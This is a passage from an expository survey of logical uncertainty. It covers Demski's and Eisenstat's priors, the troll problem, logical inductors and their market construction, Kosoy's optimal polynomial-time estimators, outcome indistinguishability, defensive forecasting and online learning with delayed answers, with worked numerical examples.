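1. Choose a finite set of sentences that includes S and is so large that the total chance of drawing anything outside it is below ε × μ(S). The process will then almost certainly draw S before it draws an outside sentence, with a chance of failure below ε.
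2. Only finitely many combinations of truth values are possible for the sentences in this set. Announcements can rule combinations out but never restore them, so after some day the list of surviving combinations stops changing.
3. From then on, new theorems can affect S only in the unlikely case where an outside sentence comes first. The credence in S therefore stays within a margin of about ε.

The surviving combinations depend on which sentences are ever announced and not on their order, so every order leads to the same limit. If the announcements eventually include every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limit is coherent with Peano arithmetic.

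This solves the problem as Demski posed it, but the bounds are weak for almost all sentences. Because the chances μ add up to 1, fewer than a hundred sentences can have a chance of 0.01 or more. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn version of the argument, notes that for any fixed margin, the credences in all but finitely many sentences can still swing from within that margin of 0 to within that margin of 1. If the process draws sentences symbol by symbol from an alphabet of ten, the credence in a conjecture of twenty symbols has a lower bound of at most 10^-20. A troll could temporarily make someone nearly certain that the conjecture is false.

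The prior's credences are also inefficient to compute, though a program can do it. The time needed to check with a truth table whether a sentence contradicts the earlier ones can double with each new component.

A more basic shortcoming is that the prior allows learning only from logical relations. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* separates recognizing such relations from using base rates, the share of similar claims that have been true. Eisenstat's prior, like Demski's earlier one, does not use base rates. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, from February 2018, tries to fix this by drawing programs that print lists of sentences instead of single sentences. Some infinite patterns then have a positive probability from the start, so a reasoner could come to expect them.

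### Should the order of proofs count as evidence?

Under both ways of conditioning, the credences after any finite list of theorems depend only on which theorems are on the list, not on their order. A troll succeeds by choosing which theorems arrive early, and the mathematician does not adjust for that choice.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, discusses an everyday version. A clever arguer wants to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can't lie but can leave facts out. He mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. Yudkowsky argues that the listener should condition on the arguer's choice to mention the stamp, given how he chooses what to mention, as well as on the stamp itself.

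Suppose the proof that A implies B comes from a presenter who wants to lower your credence in A. The presenter has m independent candidates for B, and your credence in each is 1/2. The presenter can prove any true implication from A to a candidate, and shows you one of these proofs at random, or nothing if there are none. If A is false, every implication is true, so you are sure to see a proof. If A is true, you see one unless all the candidates are false, so the chance is 1 − 1/2^m. Seeing a proof should therefore only multiply your odds for A by 1 − 1/2^m.

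| Candidates the presenter can check | Credence in A after you see one implication |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.429 |
| 5 | 0.492 |
| 10 | 0.4998 |

If there is only one candidate, the presenter can't choose among candidates, and the answer is 1/3, as before. With ten, the presenter could nearly always have found something to show you, so seeing it gives you almost no evidence about A.

The absence of a proof can be informative for the same reason. Suppose you give a conjecture a credence of 1/2, and think that if it is true, a program has an even chance of proving it by tonight. If no proof has appeared by then, your credence should fall to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3. A rule that responds only to the theorems proved so far cannot make this adjustment.

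The order in which proofs arrive should count whenever the reasoner knows something about how they were chosen, but the reasoner seldom knows enough. Demski had heard the suggestion that a mathematician could model the troll's strategy, but had not found a good way to do it. Predicting what another program will prove next means predicting the output of a computation, so the mathematician already needs credences about logical facts to do it.

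Eisenstat's prior models the presenter's announcements as random draws from a fixed distribution. After a thousand theorems that all count against A, a reasoner using this prior still expects the next one to come from the same distribution. One commenter on the illustrated version calls this way of avoiding the troll "a bit cheaty". It protects the reasoner from being led to extreme credences about sentences that were likely draws to begin with. But the reasoner would respond in the same way to a troll, a colleague who reports every result, and a program that works through all proofs in order of length.

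## What does it mean for credences to withstand efficient bettors?

A reasoner using Eisenstat's prior does not learn from base rates. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's credences as prices in a market, where anyone who spots a pattern that the prices don't reflect can bet on it. They require that no efficient betting strategy make unlimited money in this market at limited risk. This single requirement yields learning from base rates and much else.

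Requiring credences to withstand efficient bettors relaxes the ban on Dutch books in two ways. A bookmaker's winnings count against the credences only if an efficient program could compute the bookmaker's strategy, and only if the winnings grow without limit, so even a million losses do not show that the credences were faulty.

### The rules of the market

On day n, the reasoner posts a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ. The prices are fractions, and a program must be able to compute them. A share in φ is worth a dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. If the price is 0.7, the reasoner must buy or sell as many shares as anyone wants at 70 cents each.

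A deductive process is a program that releases proved sentences day by day. On day n it prints a finite list, Dₙ, which includes every sentence on the earlier lists. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

Some sentences are never proved or refuted, so a share's value is defined separately in each world. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is open on day n if it assigns true to every sentence in Dₙ and follows the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not". The open worlds resemble Hacking's personally possible worlds, except that a program can check which combinations of truth values the proofs have ruled out.

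A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day. Each strategy is a formula that takes the prices up to and including that day's and outputs orders to buy and sell shares. The formula can combine prices and rational numbers by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and dividing by numbers that are at least 1. All such formulas are continuous, so a tiny change in a price changes the orders only slightly. A trader is efficient if it can write the formula for day n in time polynomial in n. A stricter limit, such as time proportional to n, would also work, but the resulting credences would reflect fewer patterns.

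Let Tᵢ be everything the trader gains and gives up on day i, in shares and cash, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the value in world W of all its holdings after day n. The trader exploits the market if the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1 and W is open on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1+1=2" is 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process releases a proof on day 100. Until then, the sentence is false in some open worlds, and by day 99 the trader has lost $49.50 in those worlds. From day 100 on, all its shares are worth a dollar in every open world, and it gains another 50 cents a day. The trader exploits the market because its losses never exceed $49.50 while its gains grow without limit.

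A trader can also exploit a market without ever collecting a payment. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", these shares are worth at least $10 in every open world, although no proof will ever show which ones pay. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the purchase every day.

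### Buying the cheaper of two equivalent sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate trading strategies with the sentences φ and "not not φ". Let p be the price of φ and q the price of "not not φ". The trader buys q − p shares in φ and p − q shares in "not not φ", where buying a negative number of shares means selling.

If the price p of φ is 0.40 and the price q of "not not φ" is 0.55, the trader buys 0.15 shares in φ for 6 cents and sells 0.15 shares in "not not φ" for 8.25 cents. The two sentences have the same truth value in every open world, so the payoffs cancel and the trader keeps 2.25 cents. In general it keeps (q − p)² dollars, whichever price is higher. This profit doesn't depend on whether φ is true or what φ is about.

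If the gap between the prices stayed at 0.15, the trader would earn 2.25 cents a day forever. If the gap shrank to 1/n by day n, the trader would earn only 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … dollars, which never reaches $1.65. But since the trade carries no risk, another trader can multiply the order for day n by n and earn 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … dollars, which grows without limit. Other traders can multiply the order by n², n³ and so on, so in a logical inductor this gap has to shrink faster than one over any power of n.

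### Finding the prices

The main theorem is that for every deductive process, some program computes a logical inductor. The proof describes such a program, which works in three stages.

In the first stage, the program caps each trader's losses by making a copy of the trader with a budget of b dollars. If the original trader was ever down by b or more in a world open at the time, the copy stops trading for good. Otherwise the copy reduces orders where necessary to keep its total losses from exceeding b in any open world. Suppose the budget is $5, the trader is already $3 down in some world, and today's order would lose $8 there. The copy has $2 left in that world, so it places a quarter of the order. If a trader's losses never reach b, its copy places the same orders.

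The second stage pools all efficient traders into one:

1. Go through every pair of a program and a polynomial. For day n, run the program for the number of steps that the polynomial gives. If it has produced a valid strategy by then, use it, and otherwise place no orders. This list includes every efficient trader.
2. Let the k-th trader on the list join the pool on day k.
3. Include a copy of each trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on. Scale down the orders of the copy of trader k with budget b by a factor of 2^(k+b).

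The pool's losses can never exceed $2, the sum of b/2^(k+b) over all k and b. But if any copy gains without limit, so does the pool, though more slowly. Take the tenth trader with a budget of $5, whose orders the pool divides by 2^15, or 32,768. When this copy has made a million dollars, the pool has gained at least $28, even if all the other copies have lost their entire budgets. So if the pool cannot exploit the market, no efficient trader can. Oscar Cunningham noted in a comment on Yuan's article that the pool is not itself an efficient trader, although a program can compute its orders.

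The third stage finds prices at which the pool has almost nothing to gain. It uses a rule that adjusts each price by the number of shares the pool would order at the current prices, up if it buys and down if it sells, without going below 0 or above 1. The pool trades in only finitely many sentences on a given day, so a set of prices for them is a point in a cube with one dimension per sentence. The rule is a continuous map from this cube to itself, so it leaves at least one point unchanged, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. At that point, the pool buys only at a price of 1 and sells only at a price of 0. A share is worth between zero and one dollar in every world, so the pool cannot profit from these trades in any of them.

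The theorem does not give the point's location, and the point's coordinates may be irrational. On day n, the program therefore tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the pool would gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars that day in any world. The pool's gains over all days then come to at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1, so it does not exploit the market.

For example, suppose there is only one sentence φ and one trader, which buys 2 × (0.6 − p) shares in φ when the price is p. The adjustment leaves a price of 0.6 unchanged, since the trader then orders nothing. Repeating the adjustment from another starting price would not find it, because 0.5 moves to 0.7 and 0.7 moves back to 0.5. The search starts with 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3 and so on. These are some of the prices it considers:

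| Price | Order | Trader's gain if φ is true | Trader's gain if φ is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | buys 1.2 | $1.20 | $0 |
| 1 | sells 0.8 | $0 | $0.80 |
| 1/2 | buys 0.2 | $0.10 | −$0.10 |
| 2/3 | sells 0.133 | −$0.044 | $0.089 |
| 3/5 | none | $0 | $0 |

The trader may gain up to 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2 and 12.5 cents on day 3, so the search stops at 1/2 on each of those days. On day 4 the limit falls to 6.25 cents, so the search rejects 1/2 and 2/3 and goes on to 3/5.

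The example also shows why strategies have to be continuous. Suppose the trader bought one share at any price below 60 cents and sold one at 60 cents or more. At 59 cents it would gain 41 cents if φ is true, and at 60 cents it would gain 60 cents if φ is false. No price would keep its possible gain small.

### Convergence and coherence in the limit

Most proofs about logical inductors describe an efficient trader that would exploit the market if the property in question failed. The most basic property is convergence, which means that the price of every sentence φ approaches a limit, P∞(φ). If the price instead kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could buy a share each time it was low and sell it each time it was high, making at least 20 cents per swing. The trader must never hold more than one share, because if it kept buying ten times as many shares before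 each swing, its possible losses would have no limit. It must also buy and sell gradually as the price approaches its thresholds, to keep its orders continuous.

Demski's troll can cause large swings in a price, but not forever, because the algorithm's prices converge for every deductive process. Any troll whose strategy a program can carry out is a deductive process, even one that studies each day's prices before choosing the next theorems.

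The limits are also coherent. They give 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence, and if the axioms prove that A and B are not both true, P∞(A or B) is P∞(A) + P∞(B). Suppose instead that prices settled near 0.30 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.45 for "A or B". A trader could wait until the prices had settled and the proof had appeared, then each day buy "A or B" for 45 cents and sell A and B for 50 cents together. The share it buys is worth as much as the two it sells in every open world, so it makes 5 cents a day.

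Nobody needs to know when a trader should stop waiting, because the criterion covers every efficient trader, including one with the right date written into its program.

### Patterns that run ahead of proof

Demski's random theories already led to coherent credences in the limit. Logical inductors improve on them by recognising patterns earlier. Suppose an efficient program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, which may be very hard to prove. Then Pₙ(φₙ), the credence in the n-th theorem on day n, approaches 1.

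Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms do not prove that it does so for every input. For each n, the sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is still a theorem, because running the program would prove it, but the run may take far longer than n days. The inductor nevertheless comes to trust the sentence by day n, because the sentence is easy to write down. Otherwise a trader could buy a share in the day's sentence whenever it cost less than 90 cents, collect a dollar once the sentence was proved, and start again. Each wait might be longer than the last, but each purchase would earn at least 10 cents, and the trader would never have more than a dollar at risk.

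Pairing the n-th sentence with the n-th day is arbitrary. A program that lists every theorem in the sequence can also list just the first, fourth, ninth and so on, so the inductor also comes to assign high credence to the n²-th theorem by day n.

Inductors learn relations between sentences in the same way, including the one that *Inductive Coherence* requires for triples. In the example, the credences in the outputs 0, 1 and 2 eventually add up to nearly 1. If the total stayed at 1.1, a trader could sell one share in each of the three sentences for a total of $1.10 and owe only $1 once the deductive process had shown that exactly one was true. Similarly, if an efficient program lists groups of seven sentences, and the axioms prove that exactly three in each group are true, the credences in each group eventually add up to about 3.

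In the discussion of Yuan's article, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, extended this to analogies. Suppose an efficient program lists pairs of hard sentences, one about each of two kinds of mathematical object, and the sentences in a pair are usually both true or both false. The inductor's credences in the two sentences will then become close, except where a difference makes them more accurate. The mathematician Mike Shulman found this interesting but doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians use can be listed this way.

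### Late digits of π

Garrabrant and colleagues derive the credence of one in ten for distant digits by defining randomness relative to what efficient strategies can detect. Take a list of sentences, each of which the axioms prove or refute. The list is pseudorandom with frequency p if the share of true sentences tends to p in every infinite selection that an efficient strategy can make from it, even if the strategy can use the market's prices. If an efficient program can generate such a list, Pₙ(φₙ) tends to p.

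Suppose the sentences say that certain digits of π are sevens, and the price keeps falling to 7 cents. A trader can buy a share each time this happens. The definition covers this way of selecting days, so about one in ten of the trader's shares will pay a dollar, for an average profit of 3 cents per share. The trader limits its risk by never holding more than one unsettled share. If the price kept rising to 13 cents, another trader would profit by selling.

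A credence of 0.1 withstands efficient traders only if the digits are too far out for them to compute in time. A program can find the n-th digit of π in time polynomial in n, so a trader can look it up before betting on day n. The inductor's credence on day n that the n-th digit is a 7 must therefore approach the truth value as n grows. The paper's example uses digits whose positions are values of the Ackermann function, which grows too fast for any efficient trader to compute those digits in time. The digit in place 10ⁿ may also work, because the known methods for finding it take time exponential in n. In both cases, the result depends on the assumption that these digits look random to efficient traders.

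The theorem covers other base rates too. If 90% of the sentences on a list are true and no efficient strategy can identify which ones, the credences tend to 0.9. Demski's random theories gave credences of about 0.5 in a similar case.

### Calibration

Suppose an efficient program lists sentences that the axioms decide, and the inductor's credence in the n-th sentence on day n is close to 80% infinitely often. If the share of true sentences among those with credence near 80% tends to a limit, that limit is about 80%. If only 70% were true, a trader who sold a share each time the price was near 80 cents would take in about 80 cents per share and pay out 70 on average. In the full proof, the trader must also keep the number of unsettled bets within a budget.

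The condition about a limit matters because similar claims can all be true or all be false. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list in which the first sentence depends on whether one late digit of π is even, the next ten on another digit, the next hundred on a third, the next thousand on a fourth, and so on. Long before anyone can compute the digits, the right credence in each sentence is 50%. But if the group of a thousand is true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true, and if the following group of ten thousand is false, the share of true sentences falls to 10% or less. Someone who made no mistake will therefore look badly calibrated most of the time. The theorem guarantees only that, in such cases, the share of true sentences repeatedly returns close to the stated credence.

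Someone can also be calibrated while knowing nothing about the subject, for example by giving every digit a credence of 0.1. The paper therefore proves a stronger property called unbiasedness. An efficient strategy may select any infinite part of the list, and may use the prices to do so. If the difference between the average credence and the share of truths in that part tends to a limit, the limit is 0. For example, if every second sentence on a list is true, a credence of 0.5 in each sentence is calibrated but not unbiased, because a trader could buy only the true ones.

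### Sentences that the axioms leave open

If the axioms do not refute φ, then P∞(φ) is above 0, and if they do not prove φ, it is below 1. Suppose the price of an undecided sentence φ tended to 0. A trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on. It would spend at most a dollar in total but could accumulate any number of shares. Since no proof ever refutes φ, there is always an open world in which φ is true, and the trader's wealth in such worlds would grow without limit.

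This trader never receives any money. A reasoner who had to pay only when a proof appeared would lose nothing to the trader and would keep the trader's dollar. Non-dogmatism therefore depends on counting gains in any open world, and someone who cares only about actual payments has little reason to accept it. There is a better argument for non-dogmatism if the reasoner may later adopt new axioms, because a reasoner whose credence in φ had fallen to 0 could not condition on φ.

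The property extends to theories with infinitely many axioms. If someone gave each axiom of set theory an independent credence of one half, their credence that the first n axioms are all true would be 1/2ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows. By contrast, if a computable list of axioms is consistent with a logical inductor's own consistent theory, the inductor's credence that they are all true tends to a limit above 0.

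The criterion constrains only long-run behavior, so an inductor may be completely certain of something unproved on any particular day. If we replace all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 with 0, the result is still a logical inductor, because traders can win only a finite amount from one day's mistakes.

### Computable prices and a coherent limit

Mercier and colleagues proved that no program can compute, to any desired accuracy, credences that are coherent with Peano arithmetic. A logical inductor's daily prices are computable, so they must be incoherent every day. This is easy to see in the paper's algorithm, which on any given day assigns a price of 0 to all but finitely many sentences, including nearly all theorems.

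Because the prices can be incoherent, the usual formula for conditional probability can give credences above 1. If "φ and ψ" has a price of 0.12 on day 17 and ψ has a price of 0.01, the formula gives φ a credence of 1,200% given ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues cap such ratios at 1 and prove that the capped conditional prices also form a logical inductor for the old axioms plus ψ.

The limiting credences P∞ are coherent and non-dogmatic but only limit-computable, with the daily prices as successive approximations. No program can compute in general how long a theorem's price may take to come within a given distance of 1.

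### Seventeen desiderata

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 desiderata for reasoning about logical facts, most of them from earlier work. They designed their algorithm to meet only the first and the twelfth, and prove that the ten in between follow from those two.

| | A good reasoner's credences should | Logical inductors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | be computable | meet it |
| 2 | approach coherent credences | meet it |
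| 3 | be roughly coherent along the way | meet it |
| 4 | follow base rates where nothing better is known | meet it |
| 5 | be calibrated | meet it |
| 6 | avoid 0 and 1 without proof | meet it in the limit |
| 7 | give every consistent computable theory some credence | meet it in the limit |
| 8 | predict observations about as well as any computable method, given enough time | meet it in the limit |
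| 9 | allow roughly Bayesian conditioning | meet it |
| 10 | include knowledge of the reasoner's own credences | meet it |
| 11 | include trust in the reasoner's future credences | meet it |
| 12 | resist Dutch books in practice | meet it |
| 13 | approach certainty in a universal claim as its instances come in | miss it |
| 14 | be efficient to compute | miss it |
| 15 | come from thinking directed at the decision at hand | miss it |
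| 16 | give sensible answers about impossible suppositions | unclear |
| 17 | let old evidence support new theories | unclear |

No method that meets the first and second can also meet the thirteenth. For example, if the axioms of Peano arithmetic are consistent, a logical inductor's credence that no short proof leads to a contradiction tends to 1. Here "short" can mean up to f(n) characters on day n, for any computable function f, however fast it grows. But the axioms do not prove their own consistency, so the credence that no proof of any length leads to a contradiction tends to a limit below 1. Suppose this limit is 0.7, and a trader that assumes the axioms are consistent buys a share every day. There are always open worlds in which the axioms are inconsistent, and in those worlds the trader's losses grow by 70 cents a day without limit. The trader therefore does not exploit the market,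 and nothing pushes the price up to 1.

Goldbach's conjecture could end in the same way. The credence tends to 1 if the axioms prove the conjecture, to 0 if it has a counterexample, and to something in between if it is true but unprovable. This seems a minor drawback, because the inductor will still assign high credence to the conjecture for each number that an efficient program can list.

The lack of efficiency and direction is more serious. On day n the algorithm has to check truth tables for every sentence that any of the first n traders has traded in, and then search for prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend it for practical use. The algorithm also cannot concentrate on one question, so someone who wants a better credence in Goldbach's conjecture can only run the whole market for longer. In the discussion of Yuan's article, the philosopher of mathematics David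 Corfield objected that the paper promises little on what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture, which he called one of the most interesting aspects of the subject. The criterion does imply that an inductor will learn whatever a mathematician's method can predict, if the method is efficient, but this explains little about how the method works. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that how their inductor updates its credences is not very transparent.

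The sixteenth desideratum concerns questions such as what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. In 1993 a mathematician could answer that non-modular elliptic curves would exist. Once the theorem was proved, any statement could be derived from the assumption that it is false. A logical inductor has to take that assumption seriously until the proof arrives, so its conditional credences may well be sensible until then. No theorem guarantees this, because the inductor's limiting credence in the assumption is 0.

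Logical inductors partly solve the problem of old evidence. A trader added to the pool on day 1,000 can use a pattern in earlier proofs that no previous trader had used, so old data can support a new idea. But Einstein had to think of his equations before he could compare them with Mercury's orbit, and thinking of them was most of the work. The algorithm instead gets its new ideas by going through every possible program in turn.

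## Can accuracy be judged against rivals with the same computing budget?

De Finetti's theorem ties accuracy to betting, and logical induction adapts the betting criterion to limited computing power by counting only efficient bettors. We can adapt the accuracy criterion in the same way, by comparing credences only with rivals that an efficient program could produce. Because Personal Probabilism made no such comparison, it allowed a credence of 0.9 that an uncomputed digit of π is a 7.

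### A bet on a licence plate

Kosoy's *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) starts with a bet. A car drives past with the number 7614829 on its plate, and a friend offers you ten to one that the number is not prime. You can't factor it in your head, but you know that about one in 16 numbers of this size is prime, and you can see that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide this one. Your credence that it is prime should be about 1/16 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, or roughly 0.24 (Kosoy rounds differently and gets 22%). At ten to one, the bet is worth taking at any credence above 1/11. You would lose, because 7614829 = 271 × 28099, but accepting would still be reasonable.

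One plate cannot show whether 0.24 was a good credence, since a program with the answer "not prime" written into it would have scored better. Kosoy therefore judges an estimator on a distribution of problems for each size k, such as random numbers with k digits. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer to problem x is yes and 0 if it is no, and let P(x) be the estimator's credence in yes. P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if it runs in polynomial time and, for every polynomial-time rival Q,

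E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k).

Here E is the average over problems of size k, so the left side is the estimator's average Brier score. The margin ε(k) must become small as k grows. In one version it must shrink faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other inverse power of k.

Crude credences like 0.24 fail this test for long numbers. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether a number is prime, so an optimal estimator has to be almost certain of the right answer. But an optimal estimator remains uncertain about some problems from cryptography. These problems use a one-way function g, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose g also never gives the same output for two different inputs.

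1. Choose two random strings of k bits, x and y.
2. Show the estimator g(x) and y, but not x.
3. Ask whether x has an odd number of ones in the positions where y has a one.

If x is 1011 and y is 1110, the relevant bits of x are 1, 0 and 1, so the answer is no. A logically omniscient reasoner would know the answer, since g(x) and y determine it. But Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved that anyone who could efficiently predict the answer noticeably better than chance could also reverse g.

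A constant credence of 1/2 has a Brier score of 0.25, and Kosoy shows that it is optimal here. If an efficient rival had an average score of 0.25 − δ, answering yes with a probability equal to the rival's credence would be right at least 1/2 + δ of the time. Unless δ is negligible, this contradicts Goldreich and Levin's result.

### How a mistake becomes a trade

Let S(x) be a number between −1 and 1 that an efficient program computes from the problem x. A trader can sell S(x) shares in the answer yes at the price P(x), where a negative number means buying. The trader's average profit per problem is

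c = E[S(x)(P(x) − f(x))].

We can use the same program to correct the estimator. Replacing P with P − tS, for some number t, changes the average Brier score by −2tc + t²E[S²]. Since E[S²] is at most 1, setting t = c lowers the score by at least c². So if no efficient rival can improve on P by more than ε, no efficient trader can make more than √ε per problem.

Conversely, if a rival Q has an average score lower by δ, a trader who sells P − Q shares in each problem makes at least δ/2 on average. Kosoy's theorems state this equivalence in terms of errors. Apart from some technical conditions, an estimator is optimal exactly when its errors are uncorrelated with everything an efficient program can compute.

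For example, about 24.4% of the seven-digit numbers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 are prime, and an estimator gives each of them a credence of 0.244 of being prime. One in seven of these numbers is divisible by 7 and so is not prime. For each multiple of 7, a trader can sell a share that pays $1 if the number is prime, at the estimator's price of 24.4 cents. The profit averages 3.5 cents per number over the whole set. Changing the estimator's credence for the multiples of 7 to 0 lowers its average Brier score over the whole set from 0.185 to 0.176.

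Optimal estimators share several properties with ordinary probabilities. If two questions can't both have the answer yes, the sum of their optimal estimators is an optimal estimator for whether either answer is yes, provided that the estimators' errors are uncorrelated in the sense above. Optimal estimators are also calibrated. If the credence lies between 0.7 and 0.8 in a share α of the problems, the frequency of yes among those problems lies within √(ε/α) of that range. With ε = 0.0001 and α = 1/4, the frequency lies between 0.68 and 0.82.

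### Problems without an optimal estimator

An optimal estimator exists whenever an efficient program can generate random problems along with their answers. A program can do this for the one-way function by choosing x first. Kosoy's construction generates many solved problems, runs every short program on them for a limited time, and uses the program with the lowest total squared error.

A credence of 0.1 is not optimal for the question of whether the digit of π in place 10^k is a 7, which is a single problem for each k. When the digit is a 7, a rival that always answers 1 has a squared error of 0, while the credence of 0.1 has a squared error of 0.81. A rival that always answers 0 does better for every other k, though only by 0.01. The definition compares errors separately at each size, so an optimal estimator would have to be right almost every time. If no efficient program can compute these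 digits, there is no optimal estimator for them. Kosoy uses this kind of argument to show that some problems have no optimal estimator unless the estimator may receive a short hint for each size.

The difficulty disappears if we ask about a random place among the first 10^k digits. The rival that always answers 1 then scores about 0.9 on average, and the one that always answers 0 scores 0.1, while a credence of 0.1 scores 0.09. An accuracy test against efficient rivals must therefore average over many problems, because otherwise some rival will be right by luck.

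Kosoy's approach also leaves out many of the sentences that logical inductors assign probabilities to. We can settle a bet on a licence plate within a known time, but nobody knows how long it would take to settle whether there is an odd perfect number (one equal to the sum of its smaller divisors). Kosoy doubts that a credence in that kind of claim has a clear meaning.

### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

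*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presents a similar standard, derived from cryptography and complexity theory. A random case is paired with either its real outcome or a fake one drawn using the predictor's probability. A distinguisher is a program that sees the case and the outcome and accepts or rejects. The predictor passes if every distinguisher in a chosen class accepts real and fake outcomes with nearly the same probability.

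With the licence plates, a distinguisher could accept whenever a multiple of 7 has the label "prime". It never accepts a real label, but it accepts 3.5% of the labels that come from the flat credence of 0.244. This is the trader's average profit again, and the match is general. If a distinguisher A outputs 1 to accept and 0 to reject, its chances of acceptance for fake and real outcomes differ by

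E[(P(x) − f(x))(A(x, yes) − A(x, no))].

The second factor plays the part of S. A predictor whose errors are uncorrelated with everything efficient will therefore pass against every efficient distinguisher.

In stricter versions, the distinguishers also have some access to the predictor. Dwork and colleagues construct predictors for every level of access and prove lower bounds on how complex the predictors must be at the stricter levels. The standard can also serve as a practical test. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) trains a distinguisher on data the classifier has not seen and checks whether the distinguisher can tell real labels from the classifier's own.

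### Forecasting against a known bettor

The market construction of Garrabrant and colleagues has a forerunner in defensive forecasting, which Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer proposed in a working paper of September 2004, *Defensive forecasting*. In each round, a bettor called Skeptic first announces how many shares to buy at every possible price. Forecaster then chooses a price p, and the outcome follows. If Skeptic's order changes continuously with the price, Forecaster can always prevent a profit:

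1. If Skeptic would buy at every price, set p = 1.
2. If Skeptic would sell at every price, set p = 0.
3. Otherwise the order changes sign somewhere, so set p where it is zero.

Skeptic gains nothing in any of these cases, whatever the outcome. *Predictions as statements and decisions* gives a more general result, in which Forecaster can keep Skeptic's capital from increasing even with more than two outcomes. Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, showed that the method also works against experts whose advice depends continuously on the learner's own prediction. Traders in a logical inductor's market can likewise make their trades depend continuously on the market's prices, and setting prices for many sentences at once instead of one requires Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

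A forecaster can use this without any theory of what it is predicting. The survey *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) describes the predictions as corrections of past mistakes and notes the method's close relation to outcome indistinguishability. For example, if forecasts near 0.3 have been too low, a bettor who buys at 0.3 has been winning, so the forecaster moves to a price at which this bettor would no longer buy.

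*Defensive Generation* (2026) gives an efficient procedure that achieves outcome indistinguishability over a sequence of rounds, including for outcomes with many possible values. The total error over T rounds grows only in proportion to √T, the best possible rate, so the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Nobody has a comparable rate for logical inductors. One reason is that someone who predicts long computations may make thousands of forecasts before the first answer arrives, while a weather forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast.

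### When answers come late

Online learning is the study of methods that predict one outcome after another and learn from the results. The usual guarantee is that a method's average regret, which is how much worse it has done per round than the best of a set of rivals, tends to zero. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) show in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* that no method can guarantee this when the delays before outcomes are revealed grow without limit.

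In their example, forecasters predict a series of fair coin tosses. They predict the first toss once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and see each result only after making all their predictions of it. The best credence in heads is always 0.5, which costs 0.25 per prediction under the Brier score. A gambler who always gives heads a credence of 1 loses 0 or 1 per prediction. Here is one possible run:

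| Toss | Predictions | Result | Total loss at 0.5 | Gambler's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | tails | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | tails | 2.75 | 11 |
| 3 | 100 | tails | 27.75 | 111 |
| 4 | 1,000 | heads | 277.75 | 111 |
| 5 | 10,000 | tails | 2,777.75 | 10,111 |

The gambler was wrong about the first three tosses but leads after the fourth, when the sensible forecaster's average regret is 0.15. This happens again whenever a toss lands heads, however long the run. If a second gambler always bets on tails, a forecaster can avoid large regret only by leaning the right way on every toss. Giving later predictions less weight would help in this example, but not if the number of predictions per toss grew faster.

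Long computations can create the same problem. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor give the example of a physics simulation in which one chaotic component appears many times, so a single lucky guess about it makes a thousand predictions correct.

Their algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on predictions where they clearly disagree, and counts a prediction only if the answer to the last one it counted had already arrived. In the example, this leaves at most one prediction per toss. The gambler's average loss is now 0.5 per toss, compared with 0.25 for the rival, so the gambler falls steadily behind. EvOp compares each forecaster with every rival and follows the one whose worst result is best. If one of its forecasters makes the best possible predictions on some part of the sequence, EvOp's predictions there converge to the same quality. There is no such guarantee if the best available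 forecaster is good but not the best possible.

The betting criterion deals with the gamblers in a similar way. A trader that buys a share in heads for every prediction puts more and more money at risk before each result arrives, so its possible losses have no limit and it cannot exploit the market. A trader with limited risk has to wait for some bets to settle before making more. Limiting traders' losses therefore protects a sensible forecaster when answers are late, which a plain comparison of total accuracy fails to do.

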